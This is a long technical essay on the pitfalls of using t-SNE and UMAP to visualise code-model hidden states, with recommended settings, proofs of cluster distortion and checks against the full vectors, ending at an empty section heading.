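Researchers often run PCA before t-SNE to save time and remove noise. Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30 components of their image data. But McInnes and colleagues found that PCA destroyed much of the structure in one set of object photographs, and it can also remove a label that hidden states encode in low-variance directions. How much variance remains depends on the data. In *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise*, 500 components kept 88% of the variance in a dataset of 864 cells. With a small sample, PCA can keep all of the variance.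 For example, 444 hidden states span at most 443 dimensions after centring, so keeping 443 components preserves every distance between them exactly.

The starting positions largely determine where clusters lie relative to one another. t-SNE traditionally started from random positions, while UMAP starts from a spectral layout, which uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the neighbour graph to give connected points similar coordinates. *Statistical embedding* (2021) reports experiments by Kobak and Linderman in which UMAP preserved the overall arrangement as badly as t-SNE when both started at random, and t-SNE preserved it as well as UMAP when t-SNE started from PCA. The different starting positions may therefore explain why many users concluded that UMAP was better at preserving this arrangement. *ActUp* (2023) found that neither method could unroll a rolled-up sheet of 10,000 points without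 a spectral start. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) proposes that UMAP's updates can refine the starting arrangement but cannot create one, because they act on individual connections.

Some informed starts work better than others. In the examples of *Generalizable Spectral Embedding with an Application to UMAP* (2025), UMAP preserved the overall structure from a spectral start but not from a PCA start. However, if the neighbour graph falls into disconnected pieces, as is likely when hidden states form very distinct clusters, a spectral start contains no information about where the pieces belong relative to one another.

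There is less agreement about perplexity. Van der Maaten and Hinton recommended values between 5 and 50 and called SNE, the predecessor of t-SNE, fairly robust to the choice. *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) says t-SNE can be very sensitive to it, and that no obvious parameter moves t-SNE or UMAP smoothly from local to global structure. *Towards a comprehensive visualization of structure in data* (2021) argues that a large enough perplexity does reveal global structure. In a dataset with a known shape, the whole shape began to appear only when perplexity exceeded 30% of the number of points. For 444 programs, that would mean a perplexity of more than 133, well above the usual range.

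The random seed affects UMAP even when the starting layout is fixed, because both the sampling and the approximate search for neighbours are random. Fixing the seed makes a plot reproducible but doesn't make it stable. McInnes and colleagues measured stability by taking subsamples from a dataset of a million blood-cell measurements and comparing their layouts with the full layout. UMAP was much more stable than t-SNE, though part of the gap may come from t-SNE's usual random start. Van der Maaten and Hinton see little harm in running t-SNE several times and choosing the best map. That is reasonable if "best" means the lowest loss, but choosing the map that best separates correct from incorrect programs would let the labels influence a method that is supposed to ignore them.

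At a fixed perplexity, the share of the data in a t-SNE neighbourhood depends on sample size. A perplexity of 30 covers about 7% of 444 programs but only 0.06% of 50,000 tokens. McInnes and colleagues warn that UMAP's approximations can produce poor layouts below 500 points, which would include Di Cicco's 444 problems.

Adding more points doesn't help if they are near-copies. Hidden states at neighbouring tokens are highly correlated, so when every token is plotted, most of a token's 15 nearest neighbours may come from the same program. The plot will then show one clump per program, whatever else the model encodes. Including ten renamed versions of each program can have the same effect.

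### A starting configuration

These values suit a first look at one layer of a code model, with a few hundred to a few thousand programs.

| Choice | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Points | One token and one version per program | Keeps near-copies from filling the neighbourhoods |
| Scaling | Divide each vector by its length | Matches what the next block receives, apart from its learned scale |
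| Distance | Euclidean | Gives the same neighbours as cosine after this scaling |
| Prior PCA | None; 100 components for very large samples | Computing time is no problem at this size, and PCA may discard the label |
| t-SNE perplexity | 30, then about a third of the points | Shows small groups first, then the larger arrangement |
| t-SNE start | First two principal components, scaled down to a tiny cloud | Makes runs repeatable and lets clumps move early on |
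| t-SNE learning rate and exaggeration | Software defaults | These control the optimisation, not the question asked |
| UMAP `n_neighbors` | 15, then 50 | Structure present at only one value needs checking |
| UMAP `min_dist` | 0.1 | Keeps points from covering one another |
| UMAP start | Spectral | Uses the same graph as the layout itself |
| Seeds | Five | Shows which features depend on chance |

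The PCA initialisation follows the protocol in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019), which also uses a high learning rate and similarities at several scales. The defaults of 30 for perplexity and 15 for `n_neighbors` are conventions that work on many datasets, but they were not derived for hidden states, so the table includes a second value for each.

If there is time for only one method, t-SNE is the safer choice for small groups of points. De Bodt and colleagues compared the two methods on several datasets, of which the Wikipedia vectors are the most similar to hidden states. On those vectors, t-SNE kept 26% of each point's ten nearest neighbours and UMAP kept 8%. UMAP's speed helps with large samples. In McInnes and colleagues' tests, UMAP took 87 seconds for 70,000 images and a standard version of t-SNE took 1,450, although faster versions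 of t-SNE now exist.

### What cannot be read from the plot

The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot have no meaning, because the losses of both methods depend only on distances between points. Rotating or mirroring a finished plot leaves its loss unchanged, so "left" and "up" don't correspond to any property of the code. De Bodt and colleagues recommend removing the tick marks and axis labels.

The size of a cluster in a t-SNE or UMAP plot doesn't show how varied its members are, because both methods adjust their distance scale around each point. The hidden states of integer variables can be ten times as spread out as those of booleans and still cover a similar area. A group with more points usually takes up more space, so area often reflects how many examples the researcher collected.

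Distances between clusters are also unreliable. In the t-SNE example, a point 6 units away would have a probability of about one in a million, and one 9 units away would have even less. Both are effectively zero, so the loss does almost nothing to place the second point farther away than the first. UMAP's graph connects to neither point. If the integer cluster lies nearer to floats than to strings, the starting positions may be the cause. Measuring the distances between the groups' average hidden states in the full space would show directly which groups are closer.

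Even the gap around a cluster is uncertain evidence, because *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proved that a t-SNE plot can't always show how strongly clustered the original data are.

### Comparing layers

Running t-SNE or UMAP separately on each of the 29 layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produces 29 unrelated maps, which can differ in rotation, scale and arrangement of clusters. A program that moves from the top left at layer 10 to the bottom right at layer 11 may have kept exactly the same neighbours. Sivaraman, Wu and Perer (2022), who built *Emblaze* to compare sets of vectors, add that side-by-side plots become confusing with thousands of points because each plot distorts the data differently.

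The simplest remedy is Procrustes alignment, which shifts, rotates and rescales one finished layout to minimise the squared distances between matching points in the two layouts. This preserves the layout's shape, so it adds no distortion, but it can't correct differences in how the clusters are arranged. For example, if four clusters lie at the corners of a square and two neighbouring clusters swap places in the second layout, no rotation or reflection can undo the swap.

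Starting each layer's layout from the previous layer's result prevents many such swaps. But it follows from the experiments on initialisation that an arrangement can then persist from layer to layer simply because the optimisation never changed it.

AlignedUMAP, which Emblaze offers, optimises all the layouts together and penalises movement between them. In simplified form,

total loss = Σ_l UMAP loss(l) + λ Σ_l Σ_i ‖y(l, i) − y(l+1, i)‖²

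where y(l, i) is the position of program i in the plot for layer l. A larger λ gives smoother motion, but part of that smoothness is then a product of the penalty. If the model reorganises its hidden states abruptly at layer 12, the plots may spread the change over layers 10 to 14. Repeating the run with a smaller λ shows how much of the gradual movement depends on the penalty.

A third option is to pool the hidden states of all layers and fit a single layout. This puts every point on the same map, but it changes which points are neighbours. Because the residual stream changes gradually, a hidden state's nearest neighbours may be the same program's states at adjacent layers, and the plot will then show one thread per program. If the layers' averages differ greatly, it will show one island per layer instead, unless the researcher subtracts those averages first, as for PCA. The pooled set is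 also larger, with 14,500 points for 500 programs, so each layer has less room in the plane.

Sivaraman and colleagues also measure change without relying on the layout. For each point, Emblaze finds the k nearest neighbours in the full space before and after the change, with k = 100 by default, and computes

change = 1 − (number of shared neighbours) / k

The tool draws a line from each point's old position to its new one, and makes the line wider and more opaque the more the point's neighbours have changed. If a point crosses the plot but keeps most of its neighbours, its line is long and faint, and the move is probably an effect of the layout. A short, bold line marks a point whose neighbours changed even though it hardly moved.

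## How t-SNE and UMAP create, exaggerate or hide clusters

A t-SNE plot can show two widely separated clusters even when all the hidden states are almost equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues proved this with a short calculation that also helps explain why some plots are unstable.

### Adding a constant to every squared distance

To get its neighbour probabilities, t-SNE divides each weight exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is a distance, by the sum of the weights. If every squared distance grows by the same constant C, each weight becomes

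exp(−(d² + C)/2σ²) = exp(−d²/2σ²) · exp(−C/2σ²)

The last factor is the same for every possible neighbour, so it cancels in the division. For any given σ, the probabilities are unchanged, so the perplexity search finds the same σ as before and the layout step gets the same input.

For example, take 40 hidden states in two clusters of 20, with distances of 1 within a cluster and 3 between clusters. The silhouette score measures how well separated they are:

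silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here, a is a point's average distance to its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and in this example it is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. The table shows the effect of adding 1,000 to every squared distance.

| | Original | After adding 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within and between clusters | 1 and 9 | 1,001 and 1,009 |
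| Distance within and between clusters | 1 and 3 | 31.64 and 31.76 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.004 |
| σ at perplexity 30 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| Probability of picking a given point in the same and the other cluster | 0.044 and 0.008 | 0.044 and 0.008 |

The distances within and between clusters now differ by only 0.4%, yet t-SNE draws the same plot from the same starting positions.

One way to build data like this, in a space with enough dimensions, is to give each point its own axis, perpendicular to all the others, and move the point √500 along it. This adds 500 + 500 = 1,000 to the squared distance between any two points. The original coordinates don't change, so the same direction still separates the clusters by the same amount, and a linear probe could use it. The order of each point's neighbours also stays the same. In this example, t-SNE exaggerates the strength of clusters that are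 already in the data.

Bergam and colleagues proved that a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0. They also built an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. Its clusters were much weaker, but its plot was nearly indistinguishable from the original's. Running PCA first stops the constant from cancelling exactly, but in a test on 1,000 artificial points, datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots.

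UMAP uses plain distances instead of squared ones, so the constant does not cancel exactly either. But most of its effect disappears when UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour and rescales the rest. For neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes the weights only from 1, 0.41 and 0.17 to 1, 0.46 and 0.13. When Bergam and colleagues ran UMAP on the blood cells and their impostor, the clusters looked much the same but were in different positions.

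### Nearly equal distances

t-SNE also ignores the overall scale of the distances, so shrinking any dataset and then adding a constant can bring all the distances as close to equal as we like without changing the plot. Nearly equidistant data can therefore produce any plot on which t-SNE can settle, meaning any arrangement where the gradient of the loss is zero.

Two almost identical datasets can therefore have completely different plots. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this with sets of 200 points whose corresponding squared distances differed by at most 1%. UMAP was also extremely unstable on these sets. But the researchers designed the differences to produce particular plots, and the theorem doesn't show how often accidental differences would have such a large effect.

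### One point in the middle

A single extra point can hide real clusters in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clouds. After they added one point at the average of the others, t-SNE no longer separated them. The same happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points, while the PCA plot hardly changed.

This happens because, in a high-dimensional space, the average is unusually close to all the other points. If the noise has variance 1 in each dimension, two points from the same cloud are typically √4,000 ≈ 63 apart, but each is about √2,000 ≈ 45 from the cloud's centre. When the clouds are close together relative to this noise, the added point becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. If the other points are treated as equidistant, the added point receives about 55% of each point's probability at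 perplexity 30, and even more at lower perplexities. The rest is spread over both clouds.

One added point had less effect on UMAP, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

The researchers also tested vectors from the language model RoBERTa for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points (about 10%) designed to disrupt the clusters roughly halved the silhouette score of the topics in the t-SNE plot. Each of these points was the average of a cluster centre and ten random articles. Adding about 1,100 points far away from the articles did not harm the clusters.

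### Outliers that don't look like outliers

Those distant points did little harm because t-SNE can't show how far away they are. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty gap between it and the other points by the largest distance among those other points. In a t-SNE plot of many points, this ratio can't exceed about 3.3, however extreme the outlier is in the original data. In practice, it rarely exceeded 0.2.

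t-SNE limits how far an outlier can sit from other points because it gives every point a minimum total similarity. If an outlier is too far away in the plot, its similarities there are too small, and the gradient pulls it back. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent records with the rest, while PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones apart. UMAP also suppresses outliers and often places them inside a cluster, whereas t-SNE tends to leave them at the edge.

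t-SNE and UMAP are therefore poor tools for spotting a single extraction error in hidden states. If a script accidentally reads the very long vector at the first token of one program, that program will probably stand out in a PCA plot but may look ordinary in a t-SNE plot. An error that affects many programs in the same way is easier to see, because the affected vectors can form their own cluster. De Bodt and colleagues report that two-dimensional plots have helped researchers find duplicated samples and incorrect labels.

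### Are hidden states at risk?

Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and many studies plot only a few hundred states. Researchers have to measure whether the distances between these states are nearly equal and whether some states are close to all the others.

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, measured both in five general language models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the last layer's last-token vectors for 50,000 short text fragments from each of three collections. For one model, Pythia, every distance they plotted between fragments from books was above 15, and only two were below 20. The distances still varied more than those between random Gaussian vectors with 300 dimensions.

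They also found hubs, which they define as vectors among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. The hubs were not similar in meaning to the texts around them. A hub could affect a t-SNE plot in much the same way as the point that Bergam and colleagues added, even though nobody put it there deliberately.

The evidence from code models is less direct. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) took 7,735 solutions to programming problems in 11 languages and averaged each solution's hidden states over all its tokens. They then computed the cosine similarity between random pairs of solutions. At every layer, the average similarity was at least 0.74 in Code Llama, 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 0.94 in StarEncoder, a small encoder.

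Hidden states can all have high cosine similarity to one another and still be separated by quite different distances. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − cosine), so the squared distance is ten times larger for a pair with a similarity of 0.90 than for a pair with 0.99. Much of the similarity comes from a large average vector that all the programs share. This vector doesn't affect Euclidean distances, because subtracting it from every hidden state leaves the distances between them unchanged.

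*Isotropy Matters* (Diera, Galke and Scherp, 2024) gives some reason to expect the distances to vary. It reports IsoScore, a measure that is 1 if the vectors vary equally in all directions. CodeBERT's vectors for code scored 0.005 to 0.007 and Code Llama's 0.002 to 0.010, so most of the variance lies in a small share of the directions. If the variance is spread evenly over k directions, the squared distances between random points typically vary by about √(2/k) of their average, which is 3% for 2,000 directions but 32% for 20. Distances between hidden states may therefore vary as much as they would in a space with far fewer dimensions.

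None of these three studies tested t-SNE or UMAP, so the danger to plots of code models is an inference. The danger may also differ between layers and read-out positions.

Preprocessing can make the problem much worse. Whitening rescales the principal components so that they all have the same variance. Di Cicco's 444 hidden states span at most 443 dimensions after centring. If they span all 443 and a researcher fully whitens those components, every pair of points ends up the same distance apart, whatever the hidden states contained. Any clusters in a t-SNE plot of the result would come from rounding errors or the starting positions. Diera, Galke and Scherp found that a softened version of whitening, which limits how much the weak components grow, greatly improved Code Llama's code search results, but that doesn't justify full whitening before plotting.

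### Structure from noise and distortion in cell data

UMAP's developers acknowledge that the method can find structure in noise, much as people see constellations among the stars. The problem shrinks as the sample grows, so they advise care with small, noisy samples. They left methods for detecting such false structure to future research.

The early exaggeration phase of t-SNE can also create false clusters. *Cluster and then Embed* (Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne, 2025) summarises a theoretical analysis showing that, if the data are only weakly clustered, exaggeration must stop early enough to prevent false clusters.

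The most extensive criticism of t-SNE and UMAP plots comes from biology, where they are a standard way to show gene activity in individual cells. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after reduction to two dimensions, using the Jaccard distance, which is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they share no members. The average distance was consistently above 0.7; at 0.7, a cell keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours.

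They also picked out groups of cells whose members were all about equally far apart. In the plots, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within a group was 4 to 200 times as large as before dimensionality reduction. Groups with small distances between cells looked as spread out as groups with large ones.

Their results on mixing are more relevant to clusters. Biologists often colour a plot by the source of each cell to see whether two datasets mix. In one comparison of mouse embryos grown inside and outside the uterus, the cells were well mixed in the full space, but the UMAP plot made them look more separate. When the same data were scaled differently, some groups were completely separate in the full space but looked well mixed in the plot. A researcher who colours hidden states by programming language, to see whether Java and Python programs occupy the same region, could be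 misled in either direction.

Chari and Pachter also used a UMAP layout fitted to cells to place new points drawn from a uniform distribution. These points had no structure of their own, but the layout gave them a structure similar to that of the cells. Adding new programs to an existing UMAP plot carries the same risk.

To show how little the shapes in t-SNE and UMAP plots mean, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They conclude that two-dimensional plots are counterproductive for exploring this kind of data.

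### Limits on any two-dimensional plot

A better algorithm can't remove all of these distortions. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) asked how many dimensions a plot needs if it only has to keep neighbours close and other points farther away.

Two dimensions can be too few to represent a hub. Suppose a hidden state, the hub, has six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of one another. In the plane, at least two of the six must lie within 60 degrees of each other as seen from the hub. The distance between those two is then no greater than the distance from the hub to the farther one, so any distance cutoff that makes all six neighbours of the hub also makes those two neighbours of each other. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more than six such neighbours.

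Snoeck and colleagues proved that for almost all possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of points. If the plot must completely separate neighbours from other points and uses Euclidean distance, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to the number of points itself. Their formula gives at least 29 dimensions for 444 points. Clear clusters in the data don't generally remove the need for so many dimensions.

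But "almost all patterns" refers to random ones in which any two points are as likely to be neighbours as not. A pattern in which each of 444 hidden states has only 15 neighbours is very different. If every point has the same small number of neighbours, the proven requirement grows slightly more slowly than the logarithm. For plots that allow some overlap between neighbours and other points, the explicit bounds are also weak at the sizes researchers usually plot. The theorems rule out a general guarantee but don't show how many neighbours a particular plot has lost.

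### The case for the plots

Coda and colleagues describe two proofs, one by Arora and colleagues and one by Linderman and Steinerberger, that t-SNE plots each cluster in the data as a separate cluster if the clusters are far enough apart. These proofs are compatible with those of Snoeck and colleagues, because a plot can keep clusters intact while scrambling the neighbours within each one.

The guarantees assume that the data has clusters, so they don't prove that clusters in a plot come from clusters in the data. They also require the clusters to be strongly separated. Bergam and colleagues cite experiments in which t-SNE, even with reasonable settings, failed to show the clusters in real datasets that don't meet the conditions. The absence of visible groups in a plot is therefore not a reason to skip a probe.

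A second defence is that t-SNE ignores a constant added to every squared distance, which can be useful because independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to each one. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more nearly equal, but t-SNE kept showing the two clusters.

However, t-SNE cancels only the average contribution of the noise, and real noise adds a different amount to each pair. In the worked example, the squared distances within and between clusters differ by 8. If the added 1,000 came from Gaussian noise in 2,560 dimensions, its standard deviation across pairs would be about 28, which could easily hide that difference.

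The argument also seems weaker for hidden states than for cells. Measurements of gene activity contain random error, whereas a model gives essentially the same hidden state each time it processes the same program. Two programs' vectors may differ because of their variable names, formatting or length. Someone studying types may want to ignore these differences, but the model may use them, and a plot that hides them makes the types look more important in the hidden state than they are.

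In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied to Chari and Pachter. They reproduced the results for the elephant but argued that the two measures only tested how well a plot preserves distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to do. They then used the same three datasets to test whether the plots kept cells of the same type together.

| Measure, with ten neighbours per cell | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
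|---|---|---|
| Cell type predicted correctly from neighbours in the plot | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Original neighbours that remain neighbours in the plot | 15% to 40% | Under 5% |

Most of a cell's exact neighbours therefore change, but the new ones are usually of the same type. Biologists had defined the types by clustering the same data, which could favour methods that produce clusters, so Lause and colleagues also checked simulated cells whose true types they knew. They came to the same conclusion.

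The silhouette scores were much higher in the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that distances in the full space are unreliable and perhaps not worth preserving. The proof by Bergam and colleagues suggests a less favourable explanation, since t-SNE can raise the silhouette score by ignoring a constant. Both explanations may be partly right. Either way, a high silhouette score in the plot is not evidence of strong clusters in the hidden states.

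Chari and Pachter's evidence that t-SNE and UMAP distort distances is sound, and Lause and colleagues accept that such plots shouldn't be used for further measurements. The claim that the plots are as arbitrary as one shaped like an elephant is wrong, because t-SNE and UMAP kept cell types together far better than the elephant plot did. It is less clear how they compare with the full space. Chari and Pachter found that predicting cell types from 50 neighbours was consistently less accurate in two dimensions, while Lause and colleagues, using ten neighbours and partly different data, found that accuracy was similar or better.

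The remaining disagreement is about whether the plots are useful for exploration. De Bodt and colleagues and Lause and colleagues both recommend them for forming hypotheses to test in the original data. For hidden states, that seems the more reasonable position. If programs with the same type form a group in a t-SNE plot made without the type labels, that is a good reason to look for type information in the full vectors, but the width of the gap around the group is weak evidence of how much the model separates them from other programs.

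## Checking a plot against the original vectors and reporting it

A researcher who sees groups in a plot can check for them in the full hidden states, which are still on disk. De Bodt and colleagues advise against using the two-dimensional positions for this or any other computation. The checks below start with the one that takes the least work, and each detects a different fault.

### Neighbour recall

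Neighbour recall is the share of each point's k nearest neighbours in the full space that are still among its k nearest in the plot. A low value means the layout has lost neighbourhoods it was supposed to keep.

```
for each program i:
    A = k nearest programs to i in the full space
    B = k nearest programs to i in the plot
    recall[i] = size(A ∩ B) / k
report mean(recall) and chance = k / (n - 1)
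```

With 2,500 programs and k = 15, placing the points at random would give a recall of 15/2,499, or 0.6%.

When the points have labels, a second useful reference value is the recall of a layout that keeps the labelled groups apart but scrambles the points within each group. Suppose the 2,500 programs solve five problems, with 500 programs for each, and every program's 15 nearest neighbours solve the same problem as it does. The scrambled layout then has a recall of about 15/499, or 3%. Such a plot supports statements about the groups, but not about which programs within a group are most alike.

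On the Wikipedia vectors of de Bodt and colleagues, a random layout would preserve on average about 0.002% of each point's ten nearest neighbours. UMAP's recall is 8%, which is about 4,000 times better than chance but still means that 92% of the neighbours changed. The best recall that a two-dimensional layout of a given dataset could reach is usually unknown, so recall is more useful for comparing layouts than for deciding whether one is good enough.

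The comparison should use the original vectors, because a score computed from PCA components leaves out whatever PCA discarded. Near-copies also inflate recall. If the data include ten renamed versions of every program, nine of a program's 15 neighbours may be other versions of it, so a layout can reach 60% recall just by keeping those versions together.

Neighbour recall does not measure how well a plot preserves long distances, so de Bodt and colleagues also use the correlation between all pairwise distances in the full space and those in the plot. On their four datasets, t-SNE had the best neighbour recall, while PCA and multidimensional scaling had the best distance correlation.

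### Cluster scores in the full space

A plot can keep neighbours together and still exaggerate the gaps between groups. Computing a cluster score on the original vectors detects this. The silhouette score is one option. Another is the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them:

CH = [B / (K − 1)] / [W / (n − K)]

Here n is the number of points and K is the number of groups. W is the sum of the squared distances from each point to its group's average, and B is the sum, over all points, of the squared distance from the point's group average to the overall average. Random labels give a score of about 1.

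In the previous section's example of 40 hidden states in two clusters, the index is 161. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged but lowers the index to 1.16, barely above chance.

A probe can still succeed when the score is low, because the index compares total variation, which a single direction hardly affects. Drawing twice as many points from the same groups also roughly doubles the index, so a score is hard to interpret without n and K.

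### Seeds, settings and the neighbour graph

Comparing plots across the five seeds and two neighbourhood sizes in the starting configuration given earlier helps to detect features that depend on chance or on one setting. It is best to decide which run to publish before seeing the plots, because user studies reviewed by de Bodt and colleagues found that people prefer eye-catching plots, and that well-separated classes add to this appeal.

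If the runs disagree, the fault may lie in the neighbour graph or in the step that turns the graph into a layout. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, separate the two by scoring the graph before any layout exists. A point's precision is the share of its connection weight that goes to points with the same label. Its recall measures whether it is connected to enough of them:

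recall = connected / (connected + missing)

"Connected" counts the same-label points directly connected to the point being scored. A setting called α determines which points count as missing. With α = 1, every same-label point without a direct connection is missing. With α = 0, a same-label point is missing only if no chain of same-label points leads to it. If an integer variable is connected directly to three of the ten other integers in the data and through chains to the remaining seven, its recall is 0.3 with α = 1 and 1 with α = 0.

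The researchers tested the measures on 150 points in three well-separated clusters. At a t-SNE perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and each cluster broke into many small clumps. At perplexities from 5 to 68, precision and recall with α = 0 were both perfect. At 149, precision fell to 0.37, close to the 0.33 that random connections would give.

They also found a clear case of a faulty layout in a UMAP plot of 19,029 brain fibres of eight types. One type appeared to be split in two by another, but the graph connected nearly all fibres of that type, and a second run with the same settings showed them together. The split therefore came from the layout step. A silhouette score computed on the plots was also better for the second run, but it couldn't show that the first plot contradicted the graph.

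Van der Hoorn and colleagues also use the measures to choose the perplexity. This gave 606 for the fibres, compared with a common default of 30. Choosing the perplexity this way is riskier because it lets the labels influence the layout. Repeating the search with shuffled labels would show how good a score it can find by chance.

Sometimes a plot shows fewer groups than there are labels. In a dataset of 735 recordings of human activities, six labels corresponded to about three clusters. A similar plot of variable types might show all kinds of list as one group, and changing the perplexity until they separate would be a mistake.

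### Shuffled labels and an untrained model

People easily see patterns in coloured dots. Shuffling the labels while keeping the layout fixed shows how strong a pattern can arise by chance. The researcher computes a score for the real labels, such as the average share of a program's 15 nearest neighbours in the full space that have the same label, then recomputes it for 999 random shuffles. With five equally common labels, the shuffled scores average 20%. If no shuffled score reaches the real one, the p-value is 1/1,000.

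If the data contain several versions of each program, the shuffle must move each program's versions together. Otherwise the similarity between versions makes almost any label look significant.

A pattern can pass this test and still have nothing to do with what the model learned. Two solutions to the same problem often share constants, library calls and words in their output, so even random weights may give them similar vectors. The untrained baseline used for probes can check for this, with the same programs, layer and read-out position. If the untrained model scores nearly as high, the groups mostly reflect the text.

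### Length, other confounds and a probe

Researchers can colour the finished plot by other recorded properties to detect groups that have a different cause from the one they have in mind. For code, these properties include the number of tokens, the length of the vector, where the program came from and whether the tokenizer cut it off at a maximum length. De Bodt and colleagues note that in other data, an unusually elongated shape can mean that someone left the sample numbers in as a feature.

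It helps to measure the effect of program length as well as colour the plot by it. The researcher can correlate each program's token count with the average token count of its 15 nearest neighbours in the full space. A strong correlation means that programs tend to sit near others of similar length. Repeating the analysis on programs of similar length then shows whether the groups remain.

The last check is a probe on the full vectors, with the controls described earlier. It can detect a property that the plot missed, and it provides the accuracy needed to support a claim like "the model encodes types". The programs used to test the probe should not appear in the plot, because they would influence the hypothesis if the plot suggested which property or layer to test. Setting aside a third of the programs before plotting avoids this.

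### Five programming problems in one plot

In *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained encoders such as CodeBERT to give similar vectors to a function and its rewritten copies. The rewrites included renaming variables, swapping `for` and `while` loops, and reversing `if` conditions. To show the effect, they picked five random problems from the test set of POJ104, a collection of C and C++ solutions, rewrote all 500 solutions to each, and plotted the vectors with t-SNE.

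The table lists their descriptions of the plots beside a retrieval score for rewritten POJ104 programs. Programs are ranked by cosine similarity in the full space, and the score measures how well this ranking puts solutions to the same problem first.

| Model | Appearance in the plot | Retrieval score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Heavy overlap | 56.0 |
| ContraBERT_C | Local groups, much overlap | 62.8 |
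| InvCodeBERT (new) | Tight, separate clusters | 62.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | Heavy overlap | 58.6 |
| ContraBERT_G | Local groups, much overlap | 64.2 |
| InvGraphCodeBERT (new) | Tight, separate clusters | 67.3 |

The two new models improve on the ones they started from in both the plots and the scores. In the plot, InvCodeBERT looks far better than ContraBERT_C, an earlier model trained for a similar purpose, but its score is slightly lower. Since every score comes from a single training run, and He and colleagues urge caution about differences of a point or less, the two models are best considered tied.

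Several things could explain the mismatch. The scores cover more problems than the five in the plot, and t-SNE may have exaggerated a small difference. The scores also come from models trained further on the retrieval task, and it is unclear from the plot's description whether the plotted vectors come from before or after that training.

The plot shows only that solutions to these five problems form groups in one t-SNE layout of the new models' vectors. This isn't trivial, because the extra training used only Java and Python and paired each function with rewritten copies of itself, not with other people's solutions. The researchers also conclude from the plot that CodeBERT's vectors for rewritten programs often lie closer to unrelated solutions than to equivalent ones. Because this claim is about distances, it should be checked using the full vectors.

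The description of the plot gives no perplexity, seed, neighbour recall or cluster score. CodeBERT's retrieval score is 85.5% before the rewrites, so the rewrites may cause much of the overlap in its plot. A panel with the original programs would help to check this. Solutions to the same problem probably also have similar lengths, and colouring the points by length would show whether the clusters follow length.

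### Scratch projects with cluster scores

In *EmbeddedKittens*, Fein and Fraser (2026) provide more of the evidence needed to check a plot. They studied Scratch, a language in which children build programs from coloured blocks, and used two models to compute a vector for each project. The models were GGNN, a graph neural network they trained on Scratch code, and Qwen3 Embedding, a language model that turns text into vectors. They drew t-SNE plots for two tasks, computed the Calinski-Harabasz index on the full vectors, and trained classifiers on the same vectors.

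The table shows the variants in the plots. For each class, F1 combines the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are right with the share of the class's members that it finds. The F1 scores are then averaged, with every class weighted equally.

| Task and model | Calinski-Harabasz | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Six project categories: GGNN | 35.8 | 0.440 |
| Six project categories: Qwen3 | 23.1 | 0.562 |
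| Remixes of 24 starter projects: GGNN | 199.9 | 0.913 |
| Remixes of 24 starter projects: Qwen3 | 272.6 | 0.881 |

GGNN's vectors form better clusters by category, such as games and animations, but a classifier predicts the category better from Qwen3's vectors. Fein and Fraser suggest that Qwen3 may group projects by theme, putting games and animations about the same Nintendo characters together. A classifier can still find the category in directions that contribute little to the clusters. Someone who chose the model whose plot best separated the categories would therefore have picked the worse one for classifying projects.

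The remix plots show much clearer groups. But a remix starts as a copy of its starter project, and the dataset excludes only remixes whose code is still identical to the starter's. The plots are therefore evidence that small changes to a project change its vector only a little. Counts of the blocks in each project might produce similar groups, so one would need to compare the two sets of plots before crediting the models with a deeper understanding of the code.

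The sample size matters for interpreting the scores. A value of 272.6 means that about 15% of the variance lies between the 24 groups if it comes from all 34,856 remixes, but 64% if it comes from a tenth of them.

The researchers sometimes read more into the plots than t-SNE allows. They note that animations and games are close on the horizontal axis but not on the vertical one, though neither axis has a meaning. They also treat the larger spread of one remix cluster as informative. They don't report perplexity or neighbour recall in the text accompanying the plots.

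### Comparing three methods across layers

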